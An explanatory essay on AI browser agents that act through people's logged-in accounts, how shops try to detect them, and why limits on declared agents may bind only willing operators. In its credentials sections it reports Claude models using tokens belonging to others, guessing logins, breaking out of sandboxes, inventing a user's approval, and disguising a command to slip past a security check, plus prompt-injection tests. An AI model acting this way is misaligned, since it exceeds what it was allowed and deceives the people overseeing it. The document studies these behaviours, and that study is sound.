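# AI agents that act through people's accounts, and whether limits on agents can still bind them

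## What a website sees when an agent uses a person's account

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task by choosing and taking a series of actions. A browser agent works through a web browser, reading pages and clicking or typing as a person would, and a computer-use agent does the same with a whole desktop or phone. Both can work inside someone's account, such as one at a shop or bank. The operator is the company or person that builds or runs the agent, the user is the person it acts for, and the service is the website or app it acts on.

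Several large retailers now have rules that restrict agents but not people. These range from requiring that agents be identified to banning them from making purchases. A service can apply such rules only if it can tell that an agent is using the account, and it has to judge this from the limited information that reaches its servers.

### One purchase, step by step

A user who is already logged in to an online shop might ask a browser agent to buy the cheapest two-litre kettle that will arrive by Friday. Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, can do this. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet and won an injunction, which a federal appeals court reversed in August 2026, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026). *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), filed in support of Perplexity by the digital-rights group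 EFF and four other organisations, describes Comet as three components: an ordinary web browser on the user's computer, an assistant inside that browser, and AI systems on Perplexity's servers that determine what to do next.

The browser requests a page from the shop, as any browser would, and displays it. The agent then reads the page, which it may do through a screenshot or through the page's structure, a text listing of its headings, buttons and form fields. The programmer Simon Willison noted that Atlas, a browser OpenAI has since withdrawn, read the structure through the labels that web designers add for screen readers. With OpenAI's current Chrome extension, the model can work from both page text and screenshots, according to OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension*.

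The reading goes to an AI model along with the user's instruction and a record of the steps so far. The model picks an action, such as typing "kettle" into the search box, and the browser carries it out. The page changes, the agent takes a new reading, and the loop repeats. Buying a kettle might take about two dozen rounds: search, sort by price, open a product, find the delivery date, go back because the date is a Monday, open the next product, add it to the basket, go to the checkout.

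An agent may ask the user for approval before it completes a transaction. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* explains that the cloud browser, which runs on a remote computer, requests confirmation in the chat before it makes a payment or confirms a booking. Because that exchange takes place between the user and OpenAI, the shop receives a click on the order button with no record of who approved it.

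Very little of the agent's loop involves the shop's servers. EFF argues that, in Comet's case, only the browser on the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon's servers, and Perplexity's servers never contact them directly. Amazon's complaint was partly about private account information that, it alleged, then went on to Perplexity. The two sides give similar accounts of what reaches Amazon. Ballard Spahr reports that Amazon itself alleged that Comet's requests resembled ordinary browser activity.

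### Login, session and cookie

A web server handles each page request separately, so a shop needs a way to connect the request for the basket with the password the user typed ten minutes earlier. When the user logs in, the shop generates a cookie, a string of characters unique to that user, and sends it to the browser. The browser stores the cookie and returns it with every later request. The session is the period in which the shop accepts that cookie, and it can last for weeks.

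When a session has expired, the browser can enter a stored password in the login form. It can also autofill names, delivery addresses and card numbers. In either case, the shop receives the same characters the user would have typed.

A valid cookie therefore shows that the browser holds something the shop once gave to a person who knew the password. It doesn't show who or what is operating the browser now. Having the cookie is enough to get into the account, which is why OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, which announced the closing of Atlas, warned users not to share cookie or session files unless they trusted the recipient and understood what access the files might give. If a shop checks only the cookie, or only the password, it can't tell an agent in the user's browser from the account holder.

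Security specialists regard this as a defect in how agents work today. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets technical standards for logging in, notes that agents often act "indistinguishably from users" and that this leaves gaps in accountability. Part of the problem is how the agent connects to the service. Many services offer software a separate connection, an application programming interface (API), where the service can give each program its own key and limit what the key allows, for instance reading past orders but not placing new ones. The paper points out that agents bypass those controls when they operate the visual pages made for people. Unless something else restrains them, these agents can do whatever the account holder can do.

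Contracts partly fill the gap. Amazon's *Conditions of Use* (2025) make the customer responsible for all activity under the account or password, and they also bind household members and anyone else who uses the account. These terms establish who is responsible for an order, but they don't help Amazon tell whether software placed it.

### On the user's machine or in the operator's cloud

Where the agent runs greatly affects what else the service can observe. A local agent controls a browser on the user's own computer, even if its model runs in a data centre, while a cloud agent controls one on the operator's computers.

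Every request arrives from a network address. A local agent's requests come from the user's home or office connection, the same address a shop has on record from the user's earlier visits. A cloud agent's requests come from a data centre. The security company Arcjet examined traffic from ChatGPT's cloud agent and found an address categorised as "hosting" (*User agent strings to HTTP signatures*). Security teams already distrust such addresses because anyone can rent a machine there cheaply and automate it. A shop could refuse all of them, but it would then refuse legitimate agents too.

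The browser also sends a description of itself, but this reveals almost nothing about whether a local agent is in use. HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot detection, compared Comet and Atlas with Chrome and found that their descriptions were effectively the same, down to the version number. Willison had found the same of Atlas on a Mac. In March 2026, Tamar Y, a developer who wanted an extension to behave differently in agent browsers, reported in *Detecting Chrome vs Chromium-Based Browsers in Extensions (Comet, Atlas, etc)* that Comet and Atlas both returned a standard Chrome description. The reason may simply be compatibility, since both browsers use Chromium, the open-source code under Chrome, and a browser that presents itself as Chrome gets pages that work.

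Cookies vary more, and OpenAI's products cover the range. The Chrome extension can work in the user's existing browser profile, with its open tabs and signed-in sessions, so the shop receives the same cookie it issued to the user. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app keeps separate data, and the user signs in again there with help from a password manager and autofill, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. The cloud browser also starts with no cookies. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT signs in to your accounts now and stays signed in* reports that since August 25, 2026, users have been able to enter a username and password in a form that passes them to the remote machine. OpenAI says that the model cannot read them and that ChatGPT does not store them. The user completes any second check, such as a code from a phone. The session then stays on OpenAI's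 machine for later tasks until it expires or the user clears it.

The shop sees a login from an unfamiliar computer in a data centre, with the right password and code. A cautious shop might question it. Once the shop accepts the login, the new cookie is as valid as any other.

The last clue is timing. Scripts on a page can record when keys are pressed and where the pointer moves. An agent that waits for a model between actions will tend to pause, then act abruptly and exactly, and it may enter a whole search phrase at once. Both local and cloud agents leave these traces, though a local agent's can mix with those of a user scrolling the same page. A cloud agent can also keep working while the user is asleep and their computer is off. How reliably a service can identify agents from such traces has to be measured, but Amazon evidently thinks the traces matter, since its terms forbid agents to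 imitate the speed or pattern of human typing.

A cloud agent that doesn't identify itself as an agent still connects from an IP address that looks suspicious. A local agent uses the user's IP address, identifies itself as Chrome and quite possibly sends the user's own cookie, so the shop has little except behaviour to judge it by.

### How software has customarily declared itself

None of this would matter much if agents identified themselves, and software has long had ways to do so. The oldest is the user-agent string, the browser description mentioned earlier, which is a line of text sent with each request. According to OpenAI's documentation, the program that gathers pages for ChatGPT's search sends a string much like Chrome's with the name OAI-SearchBot added.

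The sender writes the user-agent string and can put anything in it. Google lists a mobile version of the string for its own web agent that describes a Nexus 5X phone with Android 6.0.1, although the agent runs on Google's infrastructure. The string also contains the name Google-Agent, which identifies the agent to websites. If Google left that name out, a shop reading the string would see only the description of an old phone. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* calls such headers "easily spoofed".

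A second custom is for a site to publish a file named robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that automated programs should leave alone. Programs are supposed to comply, but nothing in the file stops one that doesn't. Even scrupulous operators disagree about whether it applies to agents. Google says that its fetchers which act on a user's request, including Google-Agent, generally ignore robots.txt because a person asked for the page. That is a defensible reading, since the convention is for crawlers, the programs that collect pages in bulk. But it means that a shop cannot count on the file to keep out a shopping agent, even one from a company that generally follows the web's rules, as Google does.

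Published address ranges are more reliable. Google and OpenAI both list network addresses that their programs use, so a site that receives a request in Google's name can check whether it came from one of Google's addresses. An impostor will usually fail that check. But the check works only for operators that publish their addresses and run their agents from them. It can't identify a local agent, which uses the user's address. Some operators now also sign their requests cryptographically, which proves whose key signed them but also requires the operator to take part.

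### Limits now in force

Amazon has the most detailed rules. They define an agent as any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for a person or entity, which covers much more than AI. Every request from an agent must include "Agent/" followed by the agent's name in its user-agent string. The agent must not hide what it is, such as by imitating human typing or navigation, or by completing CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to separate people from computers. It must answer truthfully if a prompt tries to establish whether it is human. It must stay away if Amazon asks, and Amazon may restrict even an agent that follows all these rules. *Agent Transparency and Technical Requirements*, from the monitoring service ConductAtlas, records that the clause was still in place on August 11, 2026.

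Businesses that sell through Amazon face a similar rule. Amazon announced on its seller forum that AI agents must identify themselves as automated systems, follow a new Agent Policy and stop when told to. The change was set for March 4, 2026, according to PPC Land's *Amazon's new AI agent rules shake up sellers before March 4 deadline*.

Under the American retailer Target's *Terms & Conditions* (2026), an agent may act in a customer's account only if both the customer and Target have expressly approved it. An approved agent may sign in, fill a basket, place orders and start returns, within limits that the customer sets and can revoke in the account settings. Other agents are "expressly prohibited", and a separate line bans transactions through an unapproved buying agent. The terms also let people navigate the site with "generally publicly available browsers", which might well include browsers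 with local agents, such as Comet. The ban on unapproved buying agents would still apply to purchases made by Comet's assistant, but Target would have to notice them to enforce it.

eBay put its rule in robots.txt. Modern Retail (2025) reported that a new line there prohibited "buy-for-me agents" and any process that tries to place orders "without human review", and that eBay's file for its shopping cart blocked automated agents altogether. The wording leaves some doubt about an agent that pauses for the user's approval before paying. As the same article notes, instructions in robots.txt are advisory anyway.

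### Which agents declare themselves

Among the agents of late 2026, those that run in the cloud identify themselves to websites most clearly. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how site owners can recognise and admit them. Several large companies that filter web traffic, including Cloudflare and Akamai, check the signature automatically. OpenAI was signing requests by August 2025, when Willison found signatures on those from an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. Google names its hosted agent in the user-agent string and publishes its IP addresses. The entry for this user agent appeared on March 20, 2026, and the experimental browsing agent Project Mariner was the first product to use it, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google-Agent*.

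An operator that declares its agent in one of these ways, in good faith, could still break Amazon's terms as written. Google's string contains the agent's name but not in the form Amazon prescribes, and a cryptographic signature is not a user-agent string.

Local agents can be harder for a website to recognise. Google's entry covers only agents on Google's own infrastructure. OpenAI's instructions for recognising its traffic cover only the cloud browser, and its help page for the desktop app's built-in browser mentions no signature or name that a site could use to identify it. Comet presented itself as Chrome in the tests by HUMAN Security and in the developer's report of March 2026.

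OpenAI acknowledges that a site may block the cloud browser even if the site works normally in the user's own browser. It suggests trying another site or opening the page directly in the user's own browser, presumably so that the user can finish the job by hand. But the Chrome extension also runs in that browser, and the *ChatGPT* listing in the Chrome Web Store advertises work on "authenticated websites", meaning sites where the user has already logged in.

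## Delegated, undisclosed and unauthorised use of a person's credentials

An agent that works on sites where the user has already logged in relies on that user's credentials. A credential is anything that proves a right to use an account, such as a password, an API key or the cookie a shop issues at login. Often the user has deliberately let the agent use the credential, and the service may welcome this, object to it or not know about it. But sometimes the agent finds a credential that nobody gave it.

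### Two questions about consent

To sort these cases, it helps to ask whether the account holder consented to the use and whether the service did.

In permitted delegation, both the user and the service have consented, as Target's terms require. In undisclosed delegation, the user lets the agent use the account, but the service doesn't know or has forbidden it. For example, Comet's assistant would be doing this if it bought a kettle through a user's Target account with the user's permission but without Target's approval. In unauthorised use, the agent uses a credential that nobody with the right to do so gave it for the task, even if the service has approved the agent. If an agent approved by Target got into the account of a customer who hadn't approved it, the use would be unauthorised, even if other customers had approved the agent.

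The term "undisclosed" is slightly imprecise, because the category also covers some agents that identify themselves. An agent could put its name in every request, as Amazon requires, but keep using the site after Amazon had told it to stop. This case would belong in the category because the user consented to the access without Amazon's agreement. It is also the easiest version to block, because Amazon can refuse requests that carry the agent's name.

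Delegation is harder to classify when a site's terms don't mention agents. A small shop with such terms has neither forbidden agents nor agreed to them, and if the agent looks like an ordinary Chrome browser, the owner never gets the chance to decide. This still counts as undisclosed delegation, though it is much milder than ignoring a ban.

Suppose a shop receives an order for a kettle from a customer's home connection, with a valid login cookie. The customer may have placed it through an agent the shop approves, or through a local agent the shop bans. Or a housemate may have asked an agent to buy a kettle, and the agent, finding the housemate logged out, used the customer's open session on a shared computer. The shop may receive the same cookie in all three cases, so the login alone doesn't distinguish them, though an approved agent might also send a name or signature that does.

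If the customer used a banned agent, the shop has a complaint and the customer has none. The shop can warn the customer, close the account or offer an approved route for agents. Resetting the password would achieve nothing, because the customer would simply give the agent the new one. If the housemate's agent used the customer's session, ending that session and changing the password is exactly the right response, probably along with a refund, and the customer is a victim and not a rule-breaker. A shop that confuses the two will either lock out a willing customer as if a thief had got in, or warn a customer about something they never did. (Who is legally responsible is a separate matter, and courts have begun to deal with it.)

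### Tools, assistants and found keys

A password manager stores a person's passwords and fills them into login forms. The user has plainly consented to this. Services seldom approve these programs by name, but many label their login fields so that the programs can find them, which strongly suggests consent. A password manager also isn't an agent in the sense used here, since it only helps the user log in. Amazon's definition is wider, and a program that fills in a form unasked as the page loads might count as taking "semi-autonomous action". Amazon presumably doesn't mean to ban password managers, but it is difficult to write a rule against agents that doesn't also cover ordinary tools. Accepting password managers also doesn't mean that a service accepts agents that use them to sign in.

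A screen reader speaks the contents of a page aloud for a blind user. It relies on the same labels that Atlas used to read pages, but the user picks every link and button, so nothing is delegated and the service is dealing with its customer as usual. If the same user asks a browser agent to find the kettle and order it, the user is delegating the task. A ban on agents would cover this, even though the agent may be mainly an accessibility aid for this user.

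A human assistant who has the employer's password is a delegate. Amazon's terms bind anyone else who uses a customer's account, so Amazon evidently expects some account sharing. At a bank that forbids customers to share passwords, the same assistant would be engaged in undisclosed delegation, even though no AI is involved. A limit that applies only to AI agents wouldn't cover the assistant at either company, even if an agent would have made the same clicks.

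The assistant might then pass the password on to a browser agent. The employer's agreement to the assistant using it doesn't by itself cover the agent. Whether the agent's use is authorised depends on whether the assistant had the right to pass the password on. An employer who said "get it done however you like" has probably given that right, while one who said "keep this to yourself" has not.

An agent that exceeds its instructions inside an account it was meant to use is harder to judge. If the user asks for a kettle under $30 and the agent buys one for $45, it has done an authorised task badly. That is still delegation, and the dispute is mainly between the user and the operator. If the agent also cancels a subscription to free up some money, that is unauthorised use even though the login was authorised, because the user never gave it the session for that purpose. Consent therefore has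 to apply to a task rather than a whole account, and a single session can contain both authorised and unauthorised actions. Some cases in between will be doubtful, such as an agent that adds a warranty. Target's arrangement reduces the doubt because Target has a record of the customer's limits, whereas an instruction typed into a chat stays with the operator.

Broad access makes it harder to tell which uses of a credential a person has authorised. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people can run on their own devices. They note that an OpenClaw agent on a personal machine can, by default, reach all the files, credentials and services there. In their trials, they put each agent on a separate virtual machine, where its owner could grant narrower access, such as read-only access to a calendar. Someone who installs OpenClaw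 on their own computer with the default settings gives it access to every password stored there, but hasn't necessarily authorised it to use every password for every task.

The agent may also take instructions from the wrong person, and its owner's consent to the agent doesn't cover what that person asks it to do. Shapira and colleagues distinguish an agent's owner, who sets it up and can revoke its permissions, from everyone else who talks to it, and they warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. In their study, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make agents misbehave, and the agents sometimes obeyed people who had no authority over them.

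If an agent finds a key belonging to the user's colleague in a file and uses it, that use is unauthorised, even if the user set the task and is happy with the result. The colleague holds the account, so the user can't consent on the colleague's behalf. The service will probably record the action under the colleague's name.

### Models that use credentials nobody gave them

Anthropic's system card for its model Claude Opus 4.6, a February 2026 document about the model's tests and behaviour, describes a nearly identical case. A user asked the model to make a pull request (a proposal to change shared code) on the code-hosting site GitHub, but the model had no GitHub login. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched, found a misplaced access token on an internal system and used it, aware that it belonged to someone else.

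On another occasion the model needed to search the company's internal knowledge base but had no tool to do so. It found a token for Slack, a workplace messaging service, on the computer where it was running, and used it to ask a Slack bot a question in a public channel from its user's account. This is closer to exceeding instructions, since the token was the user's and Anthropic says the model had intentionally broad permissions on that machine. Even so, colleagues would have seen a message under the user's name that the user hadn't written.

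Both incidents happened during pilot use inside the company, not in tests. Anthropic also ran an automated monitor over about a tenth of the model's actions in Claude Code, its programming tool, and found occasional other incidents that were broadly similar, but it gives no rate. Employees of an AI developer who give a new model wide access to their systems aren't typical users, so a rate from this setting might not apply to shopping.

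The rates found in tests vary enormously with the set-up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes computer-use tasks that began at a login screen and supplied no credentials. All of the company's production models tried to guess or otherwise obtain credentials in every run. Mythos 5.1 tampered with the test environment in more serious ways in around 20% of runs.

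Anthropic had run the test because a small fraction of its training tasks had opened on a login screen without providing credentials, so a model that guessed them correctly earned a reward. The company then audited all of its computer-use training environments and found that around half rewarded hacking or made it possible. It has temporarily removed those environments from future training runs.

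The same system card also reports far lower figures. Anthropic used an automated classifier to look for training episodes in which a model used or searched for credentials it shouldn't have. On a fixed set of environments, the classifier flagged fewer than 0.01% of episodes for every model, and none for Mythos 5.1. Over Mythos 5.1's full training mix, which included newer environments, it flagged 0.43%, including attempts that the model abandoned. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, which explains some of the gap between 0.43% and 100%. Most of the rest probably comes from a difference in tasks. The login test always confronted the model with a login it had no credentials for, which few training episodes did.

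A later test by Anthropic also consisted mostly of tasks that could not be solved legitimately, because they required escaping a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to contain a model's actions. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the test had more than 1,800 scenarios and that the sandbox was deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Sonnet 5.5 in 5.1%. The rates were much higher for older models, at 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic restricts access to Mythos, but its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2, which is available to all users, as the same underlying model with stronger safeguards.

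At a rate of 3.1%, the model still exceeded its authorisation in more than 50 scenarios. But this doesn't mean that 3.1% of errands end this way, because in most of these scenarios a well-behaved model could not complete the task. The figure also combines files with credentials, so the rate for credentials alone can't be higher. The test is better suited to comparing models. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be chance, and it suggests that developers can reduce this behaviour considerably.

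The newest models often suspect that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse when it doesn't suspect one. A model may also mistake a real setting for a test. Paganini (2026), in *A New Claude‘s Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm*, describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that a testing partner had accidentally left connected to the internet.

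These figures also don't come from complete products used in people's shopping accounts. Anthropic says its assessment of Mythos 5.1's behaviour centred on the model itself rather than on particular products. Products add protections, such as the form in OpenAI's cloud browser that keeps passwords from the model. It is therefore unknown how often browser agents in ordinary life use credentials they weren't given. But it seems clear that models sometimes do this without being asked, and that the chance rises steeply when a task can't proceed without a login, which happens to a browser agent whenever a session expires halfway through an errand.

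A model can also invent the user's consent. While monitoring Fable 5.1's work inside the company, Anthropic found a case where an agent that Fable 5.1 had started refused to post a code review without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started another agent with an instruction in the user's name, which said that the user had written the review personally and didn't want to be asked again. The user had typed only "post". Auto mode, a safeguard that checks a model's actions before they take effect, blocked the command. In another case, a deletion required the user's explicit approval, and the model supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic saw such behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. Still, when an agent tells a shop that the user approved an order, the model may have made up that approval.

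Outsiders can also misuse an agent's access. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides an instruction in a web page or an email, and the agent follows it as though it came from the user. The user gave the agent the credential for a different task, so this use is unauthorised. Anthropic tried such attacks on Fable 5.1 in 110 browser environments, ten times in each. The attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode on. Anthropic had developed them against an older model, so attacks developed against Fable 5.1 itself might succeed more often.

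### Whose intention "evasion" refers to

Critics of undeclared agents often accuse them of evading a service's rules. Evading a rule usually means getting round it on purpose, and with an agent that purpose could be the user's, the operator's or, in a looser sense, the model's.

A user who has read Amazon's terms and chooses a local agent because Amazon will struggle to detect it intends to evade those terms. Many users have probably never read the terms and only want to buy something. Their delegation is also undisclosed, but "evasion" describes it poorly.

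An operator might design its browser to look like Chrome so that shops can't detect it, or merely for compatibility. Once a large shop has published a rule that agents must name themselves, an operator that knows the rule and still leaves the name out can't explain the omission by compatibility alone.

Sometimes an agent takes an evasive step that neither the user nor the operator asked for. Anthropic reports that a faulty security check was blocking all of Fable 5.1's commands to a system that tracks changes to code. The model rewrote a routine command so that the check wouldn't recognise it, and auto mode stopped it. This can be called the model's own choice without assuming that it wanted to be free of supervision. Anthropic judged that the model's workarounds were aimed at finishing the user's task, not at some goal of its own. The model's habit of guessing at login screens also came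 partly from a human mistake, because some training tasks inadvertently rewarded it.

Each kind of evasion needs a different response. The threat of a closed account may deter a user who knowingly breaks a rule, but not one who does not know the rule exists. A requirement to identify agents applies in practice to operators, since few users can change what their browser sends. Neither measure does much to stop a model that works around a check without being told to. To prevent that, developers have to correct the training, and operators have to monitor what the model does and keep other people's credentials out of its reach.

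## The argument that limits on declared agents bind only the willing

Amazon's demand that agents name themselves is an agent-specific limit, a rule that restricts agents but not people. Target's ban on unapproved buying agents is another, and so would be a lower spending cap or a slower rate of access for agents. An agent that works in a customer's session and never gives its name may escape all of them. The argument that such limits therefore fail has four premises:

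1. An agent-specific limit binds only traffic that the service classifies as an agent's.
2. An agent in a person's session presents that person's credentials.
3. The service cannot otherwise tell the two apart at a bearable cost.
4. Users and operators often gain by not declaring the agent.

The conclusion is that the limit binds only those who choose to be bound.

This conclusion follows from the first three premises alone, because if they are true, any agent can avoid the limit by not declaring itself. Premise 4 concerns how many agents will do so. If it were false, the limit would still bind only the willing, but nearly everyone would be willing, and a shop might be content with that.

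### What would defeat each premise

Premise 1 is close to true by definition when the shop's servers enforce the limit, since a server can't slow down agents it hasn't identified. But a shop can also enforce a limit later, for instance by suing an operator that advertises that its agent buys there. If such lawsuits regularly led operators to change their products, a limit could bind agents that the servers had never recognised, and premise 1 would be false.

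Premise 2 describes how browser agents work today, "acting as you" in the words of Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity*. The OpenID Foundation paper by South contrasts impersonation, in which an agent uses the person's credentials directly, with delegation, in which the service receives a token naming both the user who gave the authority and the agent that is acting. An operator can ignore such tokens as long as the ordinary login also works for agents. To defeat premise 2, someone would therefore have to show that agents no longer use that login, or no longer can.

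Premise 3 depends on how well detectors work and how much they cost. It would be false if a detector could catch most undeclared agents, including local ones, while misclassifying few people, and stay that accurate after operators adapted to it. How much cost is bearable depends on the transaction. A bank can reasonably telephone a customer before a $50,000 transfer, but no shop will do that before selling a kettle. Premise 3 could therefore hold for small purchases but not for large transfers.

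Premise 4 would be false if operators declared their agents even when declaring led to worse treatment, or if declared agents received something valuable that undeclared ones couldn't.

### The argument in the literature

Some researchers who wanted agents to carry identifiers saw the problem early. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, proposed labelling an agent's requests to show that an agent was involved and perhaps which one. A service such as a bank could enforce this by refusing agents that lacked an identifier from a trusted company. But the researchers noted that an agent could avoid the bank's API, where the check would take place, and imitate a person using the ordinary website.

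They suggested two remedies. One was software that detects disguised AI activity, which would, if it worked, make premise 3 false. The other was to require proof of human identity for high-risk actions, much as banks already check who their customers are. The service would then need to verify people rather than detect agents. Chan and colleagues warned that agents might forge or steal identity documents, and that any test would have to keep working as agents improved. A customer could also defeat a login check without forgery, by passing it in person and then handing the session to an agent.

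The same paper is optimistic that many users and developers may prefer APIs because they are convenient and using a website directly is more complex. This was a good reply in 2024, when agents sometimes struggled with simple tasks, but it is much weaker now that a browser agent can find and order a kettle through pages made for people.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) developed the identifier into an agent ID, which picks out one running copy of an agent, working for one user, and can carry certificates about it. The paper compares the ID to an aircraft's tail number. A service that deals only with agents can require an ID, but a shop can't, because human customers and ordinary software don't have one, so a missing ID doesn't show whether a visitor is an agent. As a stopgap, the paper suggests a CAPTCHA-style test, which it says will work only if agents behave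 distinguishably. The ID scheme therefore works only if premise 3 is false, at least until something else gives agents a reason to carry IDs.

The paper also proposes such a reason, which is that an agent channel (a separate route into a service for agents) could have looser rate limits than the route for people, so operators would benefit from choosing it. The paper says that encouraging this might be "time-sensitive", because agents then had trouble with pages made for people but might soon manage them. For online shopping, much of that time has passed, and a channel now has to compete with a website that agents can already use.

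South and his co-authors named the difficulty the "presentation-layer problem", after the part of a program that people see and click. They say it is "nearly impossible" to tell an agent's actions from the user's. This is about as strong as any statement of premise 3, but it is based on how the agents work, not on a measured detection rate. The paper also raises the prospect of a two-tiered web, where identified agents get access by permission and anonymous ones face restrictions. An undeclared agent in a customer's session would fall into neither tier, because the service would treat it as the customer.

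### When it pays to declare

Premise 4 can be written as a small calculation. The numbers here are an illustration and describe no real operator.

An operator that declares its agent gains b, the benefit of declared access, which might include fewer interruptions from security checks. It also bears L, the cost of the limit. An operator that hides its agent avoids both but runs a chance q of being caught and paying a penalty F, so it expects to lose qF. Declaring pays when b − L is greater than −qF, or

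b + qF > L

Let L = 10, b = 3 and F = 20. The operator's net loss from declaring is then 7 and the expected loss from hiding is 20q, so declaring is the better choice only if q exceeds 0.35. If a shop catches one hidden agent in five, the expected loss from hiding is only 4, so the operator hides the agent.

All the quantities have to cover the same period. If a shop has a 1% chance of catching any single errand, and the chances are independent, it has about a 63% chance of catching at least one in a hundred. But what an operator loses by obeying the limit also adds up over those hundred errands. Infrequent detection deters an operator only when the penalty is large compared with that loss over a long run of errands, as it would be if the shop permanently shut out all of the operator's users.

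L depends on whether rivals declare. When every operator declares, the limit slows all their agents equally and users have no reason to switch. Once a rival hides, its agent completes errands that the declared agents can't, and some of their users leave. For an operator that still declares, L then includes the loss of those users. The table keeps b at 3 and shows how high q must then be.

| Situation | L | F | q must exceed |
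|---|---|---|---|
| Established operator, all rivals declare | 4 | 20 | 0.05 |
| Established operator, one rival hides | 10 | 20 | 0.35 |
| Established operator, several rivals hide | 16 | 20 | 0.65 |
| Start-up with little to lose, all rivals declare | 4 | 2 | 0.50 |

If the shop catches 30% of hidden agents, the established operators are happy to declare as long as everyone else does. The start-up isn't, because a penalty of 2 hardly matters to it. When it hides, L rises to 10 for the others, which is more than the 3 + 6 on their side of the sum. If one of them hides too, L rises again for those still declaring. A single operator with little to lose can therefore lead others to hide, even though they would all have preferred to declare.

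The shop can respond by raising q to 0.4. The established operators then go back to declaring, since 3 + 8 is more than 10, even though the start-up stays hidden. The shop can also raise b, which is why some services now offer signed agents better access.

Cloudflare, which filters traffic for a large share of the web, has described a similar pressure among companies that gather web pages. Its July 2026 German-language post, *Ihre Seite, Ihre Regeln*, notes that established search companies use the same programs for search and for training AI, so small sites can hardly refuse those programs without dropping out of search results. The post says this advantage gives newcomers an incentive to be less transparent so that they can catch up.

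Cloudflare's own rules have since made declaring less attractive. Its category for agents includes Gemini or Claude operating Chrome. From September 15, 2026, its default settings for new domains block agents on pages with advertisements, according to Help Net Security's *Cloudflare changes AI crawler access rules* (2026). PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Agents From Ad-Supported Pages* confirms that the blocking has begun and notes that it affects tools people use to compare products. This raises L in the calculation. Cloudflare also used to admit every verified bot by default, but verification now establishes only who the bot is, which lowers b. A declared agent may now be blocked from a page that opens normally for an agent Cloudflare mistakes for a person using Chrome.

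Sites have understandable reasons to limit agents. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports Cloudflare's view that websites bear nearly all the costs that agents create. Advertising is one example, because advertisers pay to reach people rather than agents.

Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Agent-First Web*, would lower L instead. They propose that an agent should have the same access as the person it represents, including any paid subscriptions, and that sites should use rate limits and block only malicious behaviour. Agents would send signed headers stating their identity and purpose. These rules would give operators much less reason to hide. But as L approaches zero, so does the restriction on agents. The scheme would suit a publisher that mainly wants to know who is visiting. It would offer much less to a shop that wants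 agents to buy nothing, because that shop needs a high L.

### Cloudflare against Perplexity

In August 2025, Cloudflare publicly accused Perplexity of hiding some of its programs from sites that had refused them. The dispute was about fetching public pages, not using accounts, so it can't test premise 2. It is still useful for examining the other premises because one side published a method and figures and the other replied.

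Cloudflare's customers had complained that Perplexity could still get their content after they had blocked both of its declared programs. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe how Cloudflare investigated. The company bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, used robots.txt to tell all automated programs to stay out, and added rules blocking Perplexity's declared programs. It then asked Perplexity's answer engine about the sites and received detailed information about their content.

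According to Cloudflare, when a site blocked Perplexity's declared program, requests came from another program that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac and used addresses outside Perplexity's published range. Cloudflare counted 20 to 25 million requests a day from the declared program and 3 to 6 million from the undeclared one. It ran the same test on ChatGPT, which read robots.txt and stopped. ChatGPT stopped again when Cloudflare replaced the robots.txt instruction with a block page. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added rules to catch the undeclared traffic.

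Perplexity replied in two ways, first by saying that Cloudflare had the wrong company. CyberScoop reports that a spokesperson, Jesse Dwyer, called the post a "sales pitch" and said that its screenshots showed no content being accessed and that the bot "isn't even ours". According to PC Gamer, Perplexity attributed the 3 to 6 million requests to BrowserBase, a company that runs cloud browsers for many customers' agents, and said it used that service for under 45,000 requests a day.

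The second reply was that fetching a page for a user is legitimate. Perplexity wrote that Cloudflare's systems were "fundamentally inadequate for distinguishing between legitimate AI assistants and actual threats", as quoted in iTnews' *Cloudflare and Perplexity slug it out over alleged AI bot block evasion*. Fast Company Middle East notes that Perplexity didn't deny bypassing robots.txt, but argued that a site that would show a page to a person should also show it to a bot acting for that person. Bandara and colleagues later proposed a similar principle, but they want the bot to identify itself.

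The misattribution defence could well be right about the volume of traffic. It is hard to tell whose agent is using a shared cloud browser, and Cloudflare sells bot filtering, so it stood to gain from the story. But the defence doesn't explain the new domains. Nobody else had an obvious reason to visit them, and Perplexity's product described their contents when Cloudflare asked. Perplexity's claim that no content was accessed contradicts Cloudflare's account of those answers. The test makes it likely that Perplexity sometimes got pages through an undeclared route, though the scale remains in doubt. Bandara and colleagues go further and treat the case as showing that bad actors will alter their identifiers.

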